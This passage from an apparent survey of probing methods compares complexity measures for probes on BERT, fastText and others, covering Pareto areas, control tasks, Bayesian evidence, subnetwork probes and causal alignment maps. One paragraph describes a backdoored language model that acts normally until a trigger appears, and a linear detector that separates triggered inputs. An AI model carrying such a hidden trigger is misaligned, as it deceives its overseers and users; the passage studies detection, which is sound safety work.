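A normal prior on the weights thus corresponds to ordinary weight decay, which doesn't favour low rank. Weight decay gives the same penalty to a matrix with singular values 5 and 0 as to one with singular values 3 and 4, since the squares add up to 25 in both cases. The nuclear norm is 5 for the first matrix and 7 for the second, so penalising it favours the one with lower rank. The second version of Pimentel and colleagues' paper still contains the identity. The mistake doesn't affect their experiments, which penalised the nuclear norm directly and never used the prior.

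### Tagging and arc labelling in five languages

The experiments cover Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish, using annotated sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks with a common set of tags. Pimentel and colleagues probed multilingual BERT in all five languages, and RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, in English only. The baselines were fastText, random word vectors and what the paper calls one-hot vectors.

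For each combination of language, task and representation, they trained 50 linear probes with different nuclear-norm penalties and 50 with different rank limits. For the memorisation measures, they trained 50 more probes with zero to five hidden layers, 32 to 1,024 units in the first hidden layer, and up to 50% dropout. They picked these settings at random and trained each probe once on the real labels and once on the shuffled ones.

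The table gives the hypervolumes for part of speech. For the nuclear norm and rank, the paper divides the area by the maximum complexity.

| Complexity measure | Vectors | English | Turkish | Finnish | Basque | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | BERT | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| | fastText | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| | One-hot | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
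| | Random | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Rank | BERT | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| | fastText | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| | One-hot | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| | Random | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Shuffled labels | BERT | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| | fastText | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| | One-hot | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
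| | Random | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Areas can be compared only if they use the same complexity measure. A probe that ignores its input can still get some shuffled labels right by always guessing the most common one. If that label were noun and covered 17% of the words, no sensible probe would have a complexity below 0.17, and a representation that allowed 95% accuracy at that complexity would have an area of $0.95 \times 0.83 \approx 0.79$. English BERT's area of 0.79 may therefore be close to the highest possible.

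FastText, which has no access to context, rivals BERT throughout. It leads in Basque, Finnish and Turkish by nuclear norm, but only in Turkish by rank. With shuffled labels, it leads in Marathi and Turkish and ties with BERT in Finnish. BERT leads on all three measures only in English. The leader in Basque and Finnish changes between nuclear norm and rank, although the paper describes the two sets of results as similar. Most of the differences are 0.04 or less, and the paper gives no margin of error.

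The paper's text makes a stronger claim, that fastText and one-hot vectors "Pareto-dominate" BERT at every nuclear norm in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This can only be true of the two taken together, because one-hot vectors alone have a smaller area than BERT in all three languages. Their area would be larger if they had beaten BERT at every nuclear norm.

FastText's success, which Pimentel and colleagues call counter-intuitive, has a plausible explanation. FastText builds its vectors partly from pieces of words, and in Basque, Finnish and Turkish the ending of a word often indicates its grammatical class. FastText also has a separate model for each language, while multilingual BERT divides its capacity among about a hundred.

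On dependency arc labels, BERT matches or beats fastText in every language and by every measure. Its lead is 0.11 to 0.15 in English and at most 0.07 in the other languages. Scrambling the text as well as the labels changed none of the areas on the two tasks by more than 0.02.

The curves were mostly flat. Probes with little capacity to memorise were about as accurate as large ones, so there was hardly any trade-off on these tasks. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the tasks. A lookup that gives each word its most frequent tag gets between 72% (in Marathi) and 87% (in Finnish) of the tags right. For arc labels, a lookup based on the pair of words gets 58% to 68%. They conclude that such "toyish" tasks hide how much syntax a contextual encoder captures, because most of the answer can be predicted from a word's identity.

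### What the nuclear norm leaves out

The paper's one-hot baseline starts with a random vector for each word type, and training adjusts these vectors along with the probe. The vectors of every other representation stay fixed. Training the one-hot vectors is equivalent to feeding true one-hot vectors into an extra trained layer, and the nuclear norm doesn't include what the probe learns in that layer in its measure of complexity.

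For example, take 10,000 word types, with 625 for each of 16 tags. The probe should give every word a score of 5 for its usual tag and 0 for the others, which makes the usual tag about 91% likely.

- With true one-hot vectors, $W$ has 10,000 columns, and the row for each tag contains 625 fives. The rows are perpendicular and each has length $5\sqrt{625} = 125$, so the nuclear norm is $16 \times 125 = 2{,}000$.
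- If training can also adjust the vectors, it can give all the words with the same usual tag the same vector, with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. $W$ then needs only 16 fives, and its nuclear norm is 80.
- If the vectors contain a 10 in place of the 1, each five becomes 0.5 and the norm falls to 8.

All of these make identical predictions. Because the penalty applies to $W$ but not to the word vectors, it even favors shrinking $W$ and enlarging the word vectors to compensate.

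The results fit this account. By nuclear norm, the trained one-hot vectors beat the fixed random vectors in all ten comparisons, usually by a wide margin, although both encode only the word's identity. When complexity is measured with shuffled labels instead, they beat the random vectors in none of the five languages on part of speech (in English the two tie). Trained vectors also help a probe memorise shuffled labels, which raises its complexity by this measure. The finding that the simplest probes favour one-hot vectors is therefore partly due to training that the nuclear norm doesn't count. The case against minimising complexity alone still holds, because the simplest probe would be one with weights of zero.

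A related problem can arise with fixed vectors. If one encoder's vectors are ten times as long as another's but otherwise identical, a probe on them needs weights only a tenth as large, so its nuclear norm is a tenth as high. Scale might explain an odd result for RoBERTa on English arc labels. Its area is 0.79 by nuclear norm, compared with 0.87 for BERT, but both score 0.85 by rank and 0.80 with shuffled labels. Pimentel and colleagues also had a free choice of upper bound. They capped the norm at 400 when they computed areas for these tasks, although some of their English probes had norms in the thousands. As with the bound of 1 or 3 in the example, a different cap could have changed the order of representations whose curves cross.

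Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, turn this kind of dependence into a principle for choosing probes. They write that there is still no general framework for deriving probe families. They prove that if two models of the same width produce identical output scores through a final linear layer, their final-layer vectors differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the vectors span the whole space and the output layers have full rank. If the output layer has bias terms, the vectors may also differ by a shift. Lee and Kondor argue that a probe family shouldn't favour one of these equivalent versions over another.

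By that standard, rank is a better measure than the nuclear norm. If an invertible matrix $A$ changes the vectors $h$ to $Ah$, the probe $W$ becomes $WA^{-1}$, which makes the same predictions and has the same rank, but usually has a different nuclear norm. The change would therefore move a frontier plotted against the nuclear norm, but not one plotted against rank.

Lee and Kondor add a second requirement, that the family form a finite-dimensional linear space, which bounds its capacity. The only families of scoring functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of coordinates, which is enough to compute XOR as $a + b - 2ab$. Degree measures complexity in a way that doesn't depend on coordinates, but very coarsely. On BERT's 768 numbers, a linear probe has 769 coefficients per tag, counting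 the constant, and a full quadratic probe has 296,065. Lee and Kondor therefore use restricted quadratic probes in their experiments. On a task that requires comparing two words for agreement, these beat linear probes by 17 to 20 points on the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of classification.

The theorem is a weaker argument against multi-layer probes than it may seem. A multi-layer probe with bias terms in its first layer can compensate for a change of coordinates as easily as a linear probe can. The theorem excludes multi-layer probes because adding two of them generally doesn't produce another of the same size, and it isn't obvious why that should disqualify a probe.

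### Dependency parsing

As a harder task, Pimentel and colleagues propose full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the links itself. Two multi-layer networks transform each word's vector, one for its possible role as a head (the word that another depends on) and one for its role as a dependent. The probe then scores every pair,

$$\ell_{ij} = h_{i,\text{head}}^\top W\, h_{j,\text{tail}},$$

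and a softmax over $i$ gives the probability that word $i$ is the head of word $j$. The design comes from a well-known parser, from which they removed the LSTM so that the probe couldn't combine information across the sentence before scoring the pairs. The probe picks the most probable head for each word, even if the result isn't a proper tree, and accuracy is the share of words with the correct head. To measure complexity, they shuffle the heads within each sentence and see how well the same design memorises them.

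| Vectors | English | Turkish | Finnish | Basque | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| ALBERT | 0.57 | – | – | – | – |
| RoBERTa | 0.54 | – | – | – | – |
| fastText | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| One-hot | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Random | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

These areas separate the representations much better than the part-of-speech areas do. BERT leads fastText by 0.17 in English, 0.13 in Finnish and 0.10 in Basque, but only 0.04 in Turkish. In English, fastText is barely ahead of random word vectors, so what it has learned about words adds almost nothing to this parser. The curves also rise with complexity, as one would expect if accuracy and simplicity conflict.

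Marathi is the exception, with an area of 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText. The paper doesn't mention this exception when it concludes that contextual encoders contain much more knowledge of syntax. The Marathi treebank has fewer than 500 sentences, so a difference of 0.02 may well be noise. A small training set is also easy to memorise, which makes even modest probes look complex and keeps all the areas low. The result is weak evidence about BERT's knowledge of Marathi, but it shows that even a harder task can give an unclear answer when labels are scarce.

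### Whether harder tasks solve the problem

In their original abstract, Pimentel and colleagues defend parsing on the ground that its results "conform closer to accepted rankings" of the encoders. That reasoning is circular if the aim is to find out which encoder captures more syntax, because keeping only the tasks on which BERT wins guarantees that BERT will win. In the revised abstract, they drop the phrase and cite the wide gap between contextual and non-contextual vectors, which has the same weakness if the gap is the reason for preferring the task.

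The lookup results support a better argument, which holds regardless of which encoder performs best. A dictionary can list a word's usual tag but not its head, because the head is another word in the same sentence. Parsing therefore leaves more for the encoder to contribute, whether or not BERT does.

The gap between BERT and fastText still doesn't measure what BERT learned about syntax. In "the dog chased the cat", a non-contextual encoder gives both occurrences of "the" the same vector, so the parser has to attach both to the same word. BERT's vectors differ because they also carry each word's position. Even an untrained contextual encoder has that advantage, but the Pareto experiments didn't include one.

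Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) make the missing comparison for English in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. They trained a probe with one hidden layer on BERT, on BERT with its layers reset to random weights, and on BERT with both its layers and its word vectors reset. The scores are percentages. For parsing, a word counts as correct only if both its head and the type of link are right. Named entity recognition means finding the names of people, places and organisations.

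| Task | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Layers and word vectors reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

Resetting the layers lowers accuracy by 4 points on part of speech and 23 on parsing. The number of errors rises by 38% on part of speech and nearly doubles on parsing, so parsing's larger drop isn't just due to its having more room to fall. This is good evidence for the call to use harder tasks, at least for studying what the layers above the word vectors have learned. The advantage of harder tasks is less clear when the word vectors are random as well, because parsing loses more points (34 against 21) but errors grow by a larger factor on part of speech.

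Harder tasks also need stronger probes. Pimentel and colleagues found that linear probes couldn't match multi-layer ones at parsing, which they take as a sign that the task is suitably difficult. But Barez and colleagues advise caution when a linear probe fails and a multi-layer probe succeeds, because the larger probe may have constructed the property itself. Switching from tagging to parsing widens the gap between encoders, but it also gives researchers more reason to ask how much of each score comes from the probe.

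Cao and colleagues try to get high accuracy on such tasks with a probe that learns less. Their probe switches off some of BERT's weights and trains a small classification layer on what remains. On parsing, it reaches 86.9% with trained BERT, 10 points above the probe with a hidden layer. When BERT's layers are random, it reaches 54.3%, about the same as that probe. On part of speech, it is more accurate than the hidden-layer probe with trained BERT, but also slightly more accurate with both random versions, so it isn't always less able to learn a task by itself.

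They then use a Pareto plot to compare two kinds of probe on one encoder, measuring complexity as the number of bits needed to send the probe's parameters. Each switch in the subnetwork probe takes 1 bit. Each weight in the multi-layer probe takes between 1 and 32 bits, depending on its precision, so they plot both extremes. The subnetwork probe is more accurate at every complexity, even when the multi-layer probe's weights are counted as 1 bit each. On part of speech and parsing, the subnetwork probe does well with just 72 bits, one for each of 72 large weight matrices in BERT, while the multi-layer probe's accuracy drops sharply at about 20,000 bits. The plot's logarithmic axis would affect a measurement of area, but it doesn't affect whether one probe dominates the other.

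The 72 bits can't include the classification layer, which for part of speech has 768 weights per tag. Both probes have this kind of layer, so leaving it out doesn't favour either, but it makes the subnetwork probe look far simpler than it is. As with the one-hot vectors, training adjusts parameters that the complexity measure doesn't count.

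## What each measure counts as complexity, and where they disagree

Researchers use "complexity" for several properties of a probe. Two measures can rank the same encoders in opposite orders, as rank and nuclear norm do for BERT and fastText in Basque. Pimentel and colleagues call evaluating a probe's complexity "a very open problem". They ask researchers to specify whether a measure describes a whole probe family or one trained probe, and whether it concerns capacity or bias. Capacity refers to the functions a probe could compute with some setting of its weights, and bias to which of those functions training is likely to reach.

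A limit on rank restricts capacity. If a linear probe's matrix can have rank at most 2, no amount of data will produce a probe of rank 3. A penalty on the nuclear norm instead biases training toward matrices with a small norm. Every matrix is still available, and training will produce one with a large norm if that lowers the loss enough.

Learning theory's measures of capacity differ in which inputs they use. The VC dimension of a family of two-class classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way, so it depends on the most favourable inputs. Rademacher complexity uses the actual inputs and measures how closely the family can match random labels on them. Shuffled-label accuracy is a rough practical version of Rademacher complexity, with a trained probe in place of the best possible one.

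### Six measures and three tests

The table applies both distinctions to the measures from earlier sections. It also shows what happens to each measure if the encoder's vectors become 10 times as long, the probe gets more labels, or the researcher changes the prior or the training recipe. Pimentel and colleagues supply the capacity and bias entries for the first four measures. The two codes depend on both capacity and bias, because a probe needs more bits if it can't fit the labels or if it learns them slowly.

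| Measure | What it describes | Capacity or bias | Vectors 10 times as long | More labels | New prior or recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | A family with fixed training settings | Capacity | Can change through training | Changes | Changes |
| Rank, as a limit | A family | Capacity | Same | Same, but accuracy changes | Same, but accuracy changes |
| Nuclear norm | One trained probe | Bias | Falls to a tenth | Changes | Changes |
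| Shuffled-label accuracy | A family with fixed training settings | Capacity | Can change through training | Usually falls | Changes |
| Online code | A family and its learning algorithm | Both | Can change through training | Changes | Changes |
| Variational code | A distribution over trained probes | Both | Depends on the prior | Changes | Changes |

### Multiplying the vectors by 10

Scaling up vectors doesn't change the information they carry, and the rest of the network can compensate for the change. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) describes a common case in networks whose units replace negative numbers with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. If a probe looks simpler on one version of the network than on the other, the difference reflects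 only the scale of the vectors.

A linear probe with $W = \operatorname{diag}(3, 4)$ multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 4. Its nuclear norm is 7 and its rank is 2. If the input vectors are scaled up by 10, a probe with $W = \operatorname{diag}(0.3, 0.4)$ makes the same predictions. Its nuclear norm is only 0.7, but its rank is still 2.

Scale also affects training with a nuclear-norm penalty. If $V = 10W$, then

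$$-\sum_i \log p_W(t_i \mid 10h_i) + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_* = -\sum_i \log p_V(t_i \mid h_i) + \tfrac{\lambda}{10}\lVert V\rVert_*,$$

so making the vectors 10 times as long has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a tenth. If this happens to every encoder in a comparison, all the norms shrink by the same factor and the same probes dominate. But a fixed cap of 400 now admits probes that used to have norms of up to 4,000, which can change the order of the areas.

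Whitening the vectors first, with a linear map that gives every direction a variance of 1, would prevent this. If two versions of an encoder differ by an invertible linear map, their whitened vectors differ only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves the nuclear norm unchanged. But whitening also stretches the vectors along directions in which they barely vary, so a probe that relies on those directions looks simpler than before.

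Selectivity, shuffled-label accuracy and the online code depend only on predictions, but the scale of the vectors can still affect them in practice by changing how fast the probe learns. With plain gradient descent, vectors 10 times as long make each early update to the weights about 10 times as large, and each weight has 10 times the effect on the scores, so the scores move about 100 times as far. Voita and Titov used Adam, whose step size depends much less on gradient size, which reduces the factor to about 10. If a probe trains for a fixed number of steps or stops early, rescaling the vectors may therefore change how many labels it memorises.

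With the variational code, the effect of rescaling the vectors depends on the prior. Suppose the prior on a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and after training the weight has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.1. The weight then adds 9.1 bits to the codelength. If the vectors are 10 times as long, a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.01 give the same predictions, and the weight adds 6.0 bits. Lengthening the vectors by another factor of 10 raises this to 9.2 bits, because the prior is now much too wide.

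Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, developed the method behind Voita and Titov's variational code. They offer two priors:

- The log-uniform prior gives a weight $w$ a density proportional to $1/|w|$, so the range from 0.1 to 1 gets the same share as the range from 1 to 10. The cost then depends on how uncertain the weights are relative to their size, and the factor of 10 cancels.
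- The half-Cauchy prior has a scale parameter that the researcher sets, so the factor need not cancel.

Voita and Titov don't say in their paper which prior they used. The log-uniform prior has infinite total probability, so Alice and Bob couldn't build an actual code from it, and it determines the codelength only up to a constant.

The method's pruning also depends on the direction of the coordinate axes. Voita and Titov's part-of-speech probe on ELMo's first layer kept 664 of its 1,024 inputs. Rotating ELMo's vectors would make each old coordinate a mixture of many new ones, and training would probably find fewer inputs to remove. Lee and Kondor prove a related result for polynomial probes: any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves their low-rank structure but generally not their sparsity. A log-uniform variational code can therefore be sensitive to rotation but not to scale,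 the reverse of the nuclear norm.

Rotating a model's internal coordinates can change practical conclusions even though the model's outputs stay the same. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested a standard method for deciding how many components of a representation to keep, which compares the data with a version in which each coordinate's values are shuffled separately. Rotating the internal coordinates of five language models changed a median of 26% of the yes-or-no decisions based on this method. Karasan argues that any statistic meant to describe a model's function must be the same in every coordinate system that preserves the function. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* is less strict, treating insensitivity to scale as desirable but not necessary.

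### More data and different training

When complexity is measured by shuffled-label accuracy, the same probe family can look simpler on more data. A linear probe with a bias term can fit any two-class labelling of 769 of BERT's 768-dimensional vectors if the vectors are affinely independent, so its shuffled-label accuracy on 769 words can reach 100%. On a million words with two equally common labels, it would be only a little above 50%.

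The nuclear norm tends to grow with the number of words, because Pimentel and colleagues add up the loss over all the words, so a fixed penalty matters less. The order of two codelengths can also reverse as the number of words grows. Only a limit on rank stays the same, though the accuracy at each rank still changes.

Selectivity is a property of a probe family and its training settings together, so the real and control probes need the same settings. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* gives each control probe the penalty already chosen for the corresponding real probe. When the control labels were shuffled within each position, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers. Tuning the control probes separately would have measured how much a probe could memorise at its best, which may be more than the real probe could memorise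 with its own settings.

Complexity measures on different scales can't be plotted on the same axis. *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?* (2022) uses a toolkit that measures linear probes by nuclear norm and multi-layer probes by the size of their hidden layers. The probes can therefore be ranked by complexity within each group, but not between them.

Rank comes closest to passing all three tests, but it applies only to linear maps, can't exceed the number of tags, and measures only how many directions a probe reads. For most questions, it makes more sense to fix the scale of the vectors, the amount of data and the training recipe, then check whether a second measure puts the probes in the same order.

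### Bayesian evidence instead of a complexity measure

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, try to avoid choosing a complexity measure. They treat a representation and a probe as a single model of the labels, and score it by its Bayesian evidence. This is the probability that the model gives to the whole set of labels before training, averaged over the prior on the probe's weights:

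$$p(y \mid h, P) = \int p(y \mid h, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta.$$

Here $P$ is a probe specification (an architecture and a prior). A representation's score is the highest evidence that any allowed specification achieves with it. Immer and colleagues call this score the representation's inductive bias for the task, because it measures how well the representation suits the task before the probe has learned anything.

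For example, suppose eight yes-or-no labels all match a feature $x$ in the representation. Specification S has two equally likely rules, "answer $x$" and "answer the opposite". Specification L has 256 equally likely rules, one for each possible labelling. Every rule gives each of its answers a probability of 0.9.

- Under S, the evidence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^8 + 0.1^8) \approx 0.215$, which corresponds to 2.2 bits.
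- Under L, it is $1/256$, which corresponds to 8 bits.

L has a rule that fits the labels as well as the best rule in S, but it also has rules for every other labelling, so each rule gets little prior probability. If $x$ matched only four of the eight labels, the evidence under S would be $0.9^4 \times 0.1^4$, or 13.9 bits, and L would have the higher evidence. The evidence therefore penalises a probe that is too rigid as well as one that is too flexible. The number of bits is the length of the ideal Bayesian code, and the variational code length is an upper bound on it.

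Immer and colleagues can't compute the integral exactly for neural probes, so they approximate the distribution over trained weights by a bell curve. They allow linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. Training adjusts the strength of weight decay separately for each layer's weights and biases. This should make the evidence insensitive to the factor of 10, because making the prior on the first layer's weights a tenth as wide exactly offsets making the vectors 10 times as long.

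They tested 28 tasks and, in six languages, compared multilingual BERT with fastText on single-word properties and dependency arc labels. FastText did better on tense, and on every single-word task in Turkish. BERT did better on grammatical case in the other languages, and on arc labels in every language. The Turkish result agrees with the Pareto areas for part of speech, where fastText led under all three complexity measures.

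The best probe usually had a hidden layer, so a comparison limited to linear probes would have understated what some representations offer. But linear probes could also be too flexible. When predicting German parts of speech from BERT, a linear probe with weak weight decay fitted the training data much better than the test data. For the yes-or-no reading task BoolQ and a textual entailment test, the best probe was linear, but the evidence was hardly higher than for random vectors. Immer and colleagues suspect that these probes mostly ignored their input and predicted the most common answer.

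Immer and colleagues' approach is useful because it removes the need to choose one probe in advance. They write that, unlike the Pareto hypervolume, it doesn't depend on a complexity metric. But the researcher still decides what counts as complex by choosing the allowed architectures and the form of the prior, which together determine how much accuracy each kind of probe must gain to be preferred.

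Immer and colleagues also report that random representations never beat trained ones, and present this as a solution to the problem that Zhang and Bowman found. This doesn't follow, because their random representation is a new vector for every occurrence of a word and contains no information, whereas Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs preserve information about the word and its neighbours. Immer and colleagues had a second baseline with one random vector per word type, but no untrained encoder. They attribute the earlier results to overfitting, although the untrained LSTMs scored well on held-out sentences.

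### Searching for a subnetwork

The subnetwork probe that Cao and colleagues compared with a multi-layer one searches BERT for a part that already performs the task. The search works as follows:

1. They attach a small classification layer to BERT and keep BERT's own weights fixed.
2. They give each neuron in BERT's weight matrices a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights.
3. They train the masks and the classification layer on labelled examples. Random noise in the masks lets gradient descent search over choices that are mostly 0 or 1.
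4. They penalise masks that aren't zero. The penalty is off for the first quarter of training, rises steadily over the next half and then stays constant.

This count treats BERT as having 72 matrices of 768 by 768 weights, so the search involves 55,296 yes-or-no choices. The multi-layer probe in the comparison has about 1.2 million weights, excluding its classification layer. The table gives percentage scores for the subnetwork probe and for fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

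| Task | Subnetwork: trained BERT | Layers reset | All reset | Fine-tuning: trained BERT | Layers reset | All reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Named entities | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

On parsing, the subnetwork probe scores within 3 points of fine-tuning when BERT's layers are trained, but 25 points below it when they are random. It therefore gets most of the accuracy of fine-tuning while learning much less by itself. Resetting the layers lowers its parsing score by 33 points, compared with 23 for the multi-layer probe, so the subnetwork probe also separates trained from random layers more clearly. On part of speech, the two probes differ little.

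Cao and colleagues varied the subnetwork probe's complexity by going from one mask per matrix to one per weight, and the multi-layer probe's by limiting the rank of its hidden layer to values between 1 and 768. In their Pareto comparison, the subnetwork probe beat the multi-layer probe at every complexity.

Choosing masks is still a form of learning, so a successful subnetwork doesn't prove that the encoder already performed the task. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers taught an image network new tasks by masking its weights. The random versions of BERT are more important evidence, and the location of the subnetworks also helps. In trained BERT, the remaining weights for part of speech were in the lowest layers, followed by those for parsing and then those for named entities. With random layers, they were spread evenly. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers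 in Compositional Generalization* (2025) later used the same kind of mask and penalty.

### Evidence about a network, or a detector

Current guidance recommends several of these checks without choosing one measure. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to prefer simple probes, compare them with probes on random representations, and consider description length. Their standards for probing studies also include:

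- a control-task baseline;
- results across layers, not just the best layer;
- repeats with different random seeds and data splits;
- a test of whether the network uses the property.

One such test is amnesic probing, which removes the direction $w$ that a linear probe reads,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and measures how the network's behaviour changes. If it gets worse at a task, that is evidence that it was using the information, provided that the removal didn't damage anything else. If nothing changes, the network may have another copy. None of the complexity measures can replace this test, because a property can be very easy to extract and still have no effect on the output.

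The guidance gives no rule for when the measures disagree. Li and colleagues had this problem with their probe built from GPT-2, which was the least selective of three but gained the most from GPT-2's training. One check is to change the probe family and see whether the conclusion still holds. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) did this with two language models, one of which also processes images. Multi-layer probes raised the accuracy for both, but the same model stayed ahead, and its accuracy still rose up to layer 20 and then declined. This agreement between probe families supports the comparison between the models, but it doesn't support treating any particular accuracy as a measure of what they encode.

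These precautions apply to probes used as evidence about a network. If a probe is used only as a detector, its performance on new inputs matters more than its capacity. A multi-layer probe that learned most of the task by itself is poor evidence of what the encoder represents, but it may be the better detector. Capacity matters for a detector mainly when it leads to overfitting, which a good held-out test can reveal.

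The backdoor detector that Barez and colleagues describe is an example. The language model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. Researchers built the linear detector from pairs of prompts that asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, one answered "yes" and the other "no". The detector's direction was the difference between the average vectors for the two answers. The examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an area under the ROC curve above 99%. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of input were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. This explanation makes the result weak evidence that the chosen direction represents danger.

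Held-out performance is useful only if the test inputs resemble those the detector will be used on. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes predicting language learners' proficiency from their essays fail to generalize from one corpus to another. A random split of one corpus would not test for that failure. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) examines how probes for the truth of medical answers perform when the register, specialty or corpus changes. It also compares a linear probe with one that has 128 hidden units, to see whether the linear probe misses part of the signal. A gain from the hidden units would be a reason to use them in a detector if it persisted on the new data.

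Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection and for auditing whether a model encodes sensitive information, but they consider it inappropriate to evaluate a model's alignment or safety from probing results.

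## The same problem in sparse autoencoders and causal alignment maps

A probe can't show whether a network uses a property, so some researchers intervened on the network's vectors, as in amnesic probing. Others used sparse autoencoders to find properties without choosing them in advance. Like probing, both methods train something on the network's vectors, and both can give good scores on untrained networks.

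### Properties that the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained encoders on a task that a chosen property could not help to solve, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For tense, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Every training example then has the same tense, so tense doesn't help an encoder choose between the three answers. They compared these encoders with others trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. They repeated the experiment for grammatical number (singular or plural), separately for subjects and objects.

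The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent for an LSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Trained word vectors: ordinary pairs | Property held constant | Random word vectors: ordinary pairs | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

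Holding the property constant changed the scores by less than a point. Much of the information came from the trained word vectors, but the probes still beat guessing when the word vectors started out random. The probes can't have done this by memorising words, because the words that carry the property in their test data did not occur in their training data.

The control is imperfect because the automatic tense labels matched those of the probing dataset for only 89% of sentences, so some "past-tense" pairs probably contained other tenses. A second experiment avoids this problem. The task was to say whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* begin with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the *c* well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. They did worse on smaller encoders, which can hold less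 irrelevant information. Larger probes did not reliably do better.

### Swapping part of a network's state

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. A common example is the hierarchical equality task, in which the input is two pairs of items and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm sets $p$ to 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, sets $q$ the same way for the second pair, and answers "yes" if $p = q$.

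Suppose a network's hidden layer has two units, $u = p + q$ and $v = p - q$, and the network answers "yes" when $v = 0$. Take two inputs:

- In the base input, only the first pair matches, so $p = 0$, $q = 1$ and $(u, v) = (1, -1)$.
- In the source input, only the second pair matches, so $p = 1$, $q = 0$ and $(u, v) = (1, 1)$.

The answer to each is "no". An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base input but gives $p$ its value from the source input. This makes $p = q = 1$, so the answer becomes "yes". If the network implements this algorithm, the matching change to its hidden layer should also produce "yes".

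Neither unit stores $p$ alone. Copying $u$ from the source leaves $(1, -1)$ and copying $v$ gives $(1, 1)$, so the network answers "no" either way. The researcher therefore needs an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that turns the hidden state into coordinates matching the algorithm's variables. Here $\phi(u, v) = \big(\tfrac{u+v}{2}, \tfrac{u-v}{2}\big) = (p, q)$. Swapping in the source's $p$ gives $(p, q) = (1, 1)$, and inverting the map gives $(u, v) = (2, 0)$. The network now answers "yes", as the algorithm does. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, on held-out inputs, after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

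In a real network, nobody knows $\phi$ beforehand. The usual method trains it by gradient descent so that the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's. The researcher has to choose a family of maps, just as a probing researcher chooses a family of probes. Most work allows only linear maps.

### What an unrestricted map can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test is empty. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some alignment map makes every interchange intervention come out right, given five assumptions:

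1. Someone could in principle list all the possible inputs one by one, as is true of texts.
2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer. Pimentel and colleagues assumed much the same about BERT in their argument about mutual information.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that would make the network give it.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
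5. The network solves the task.

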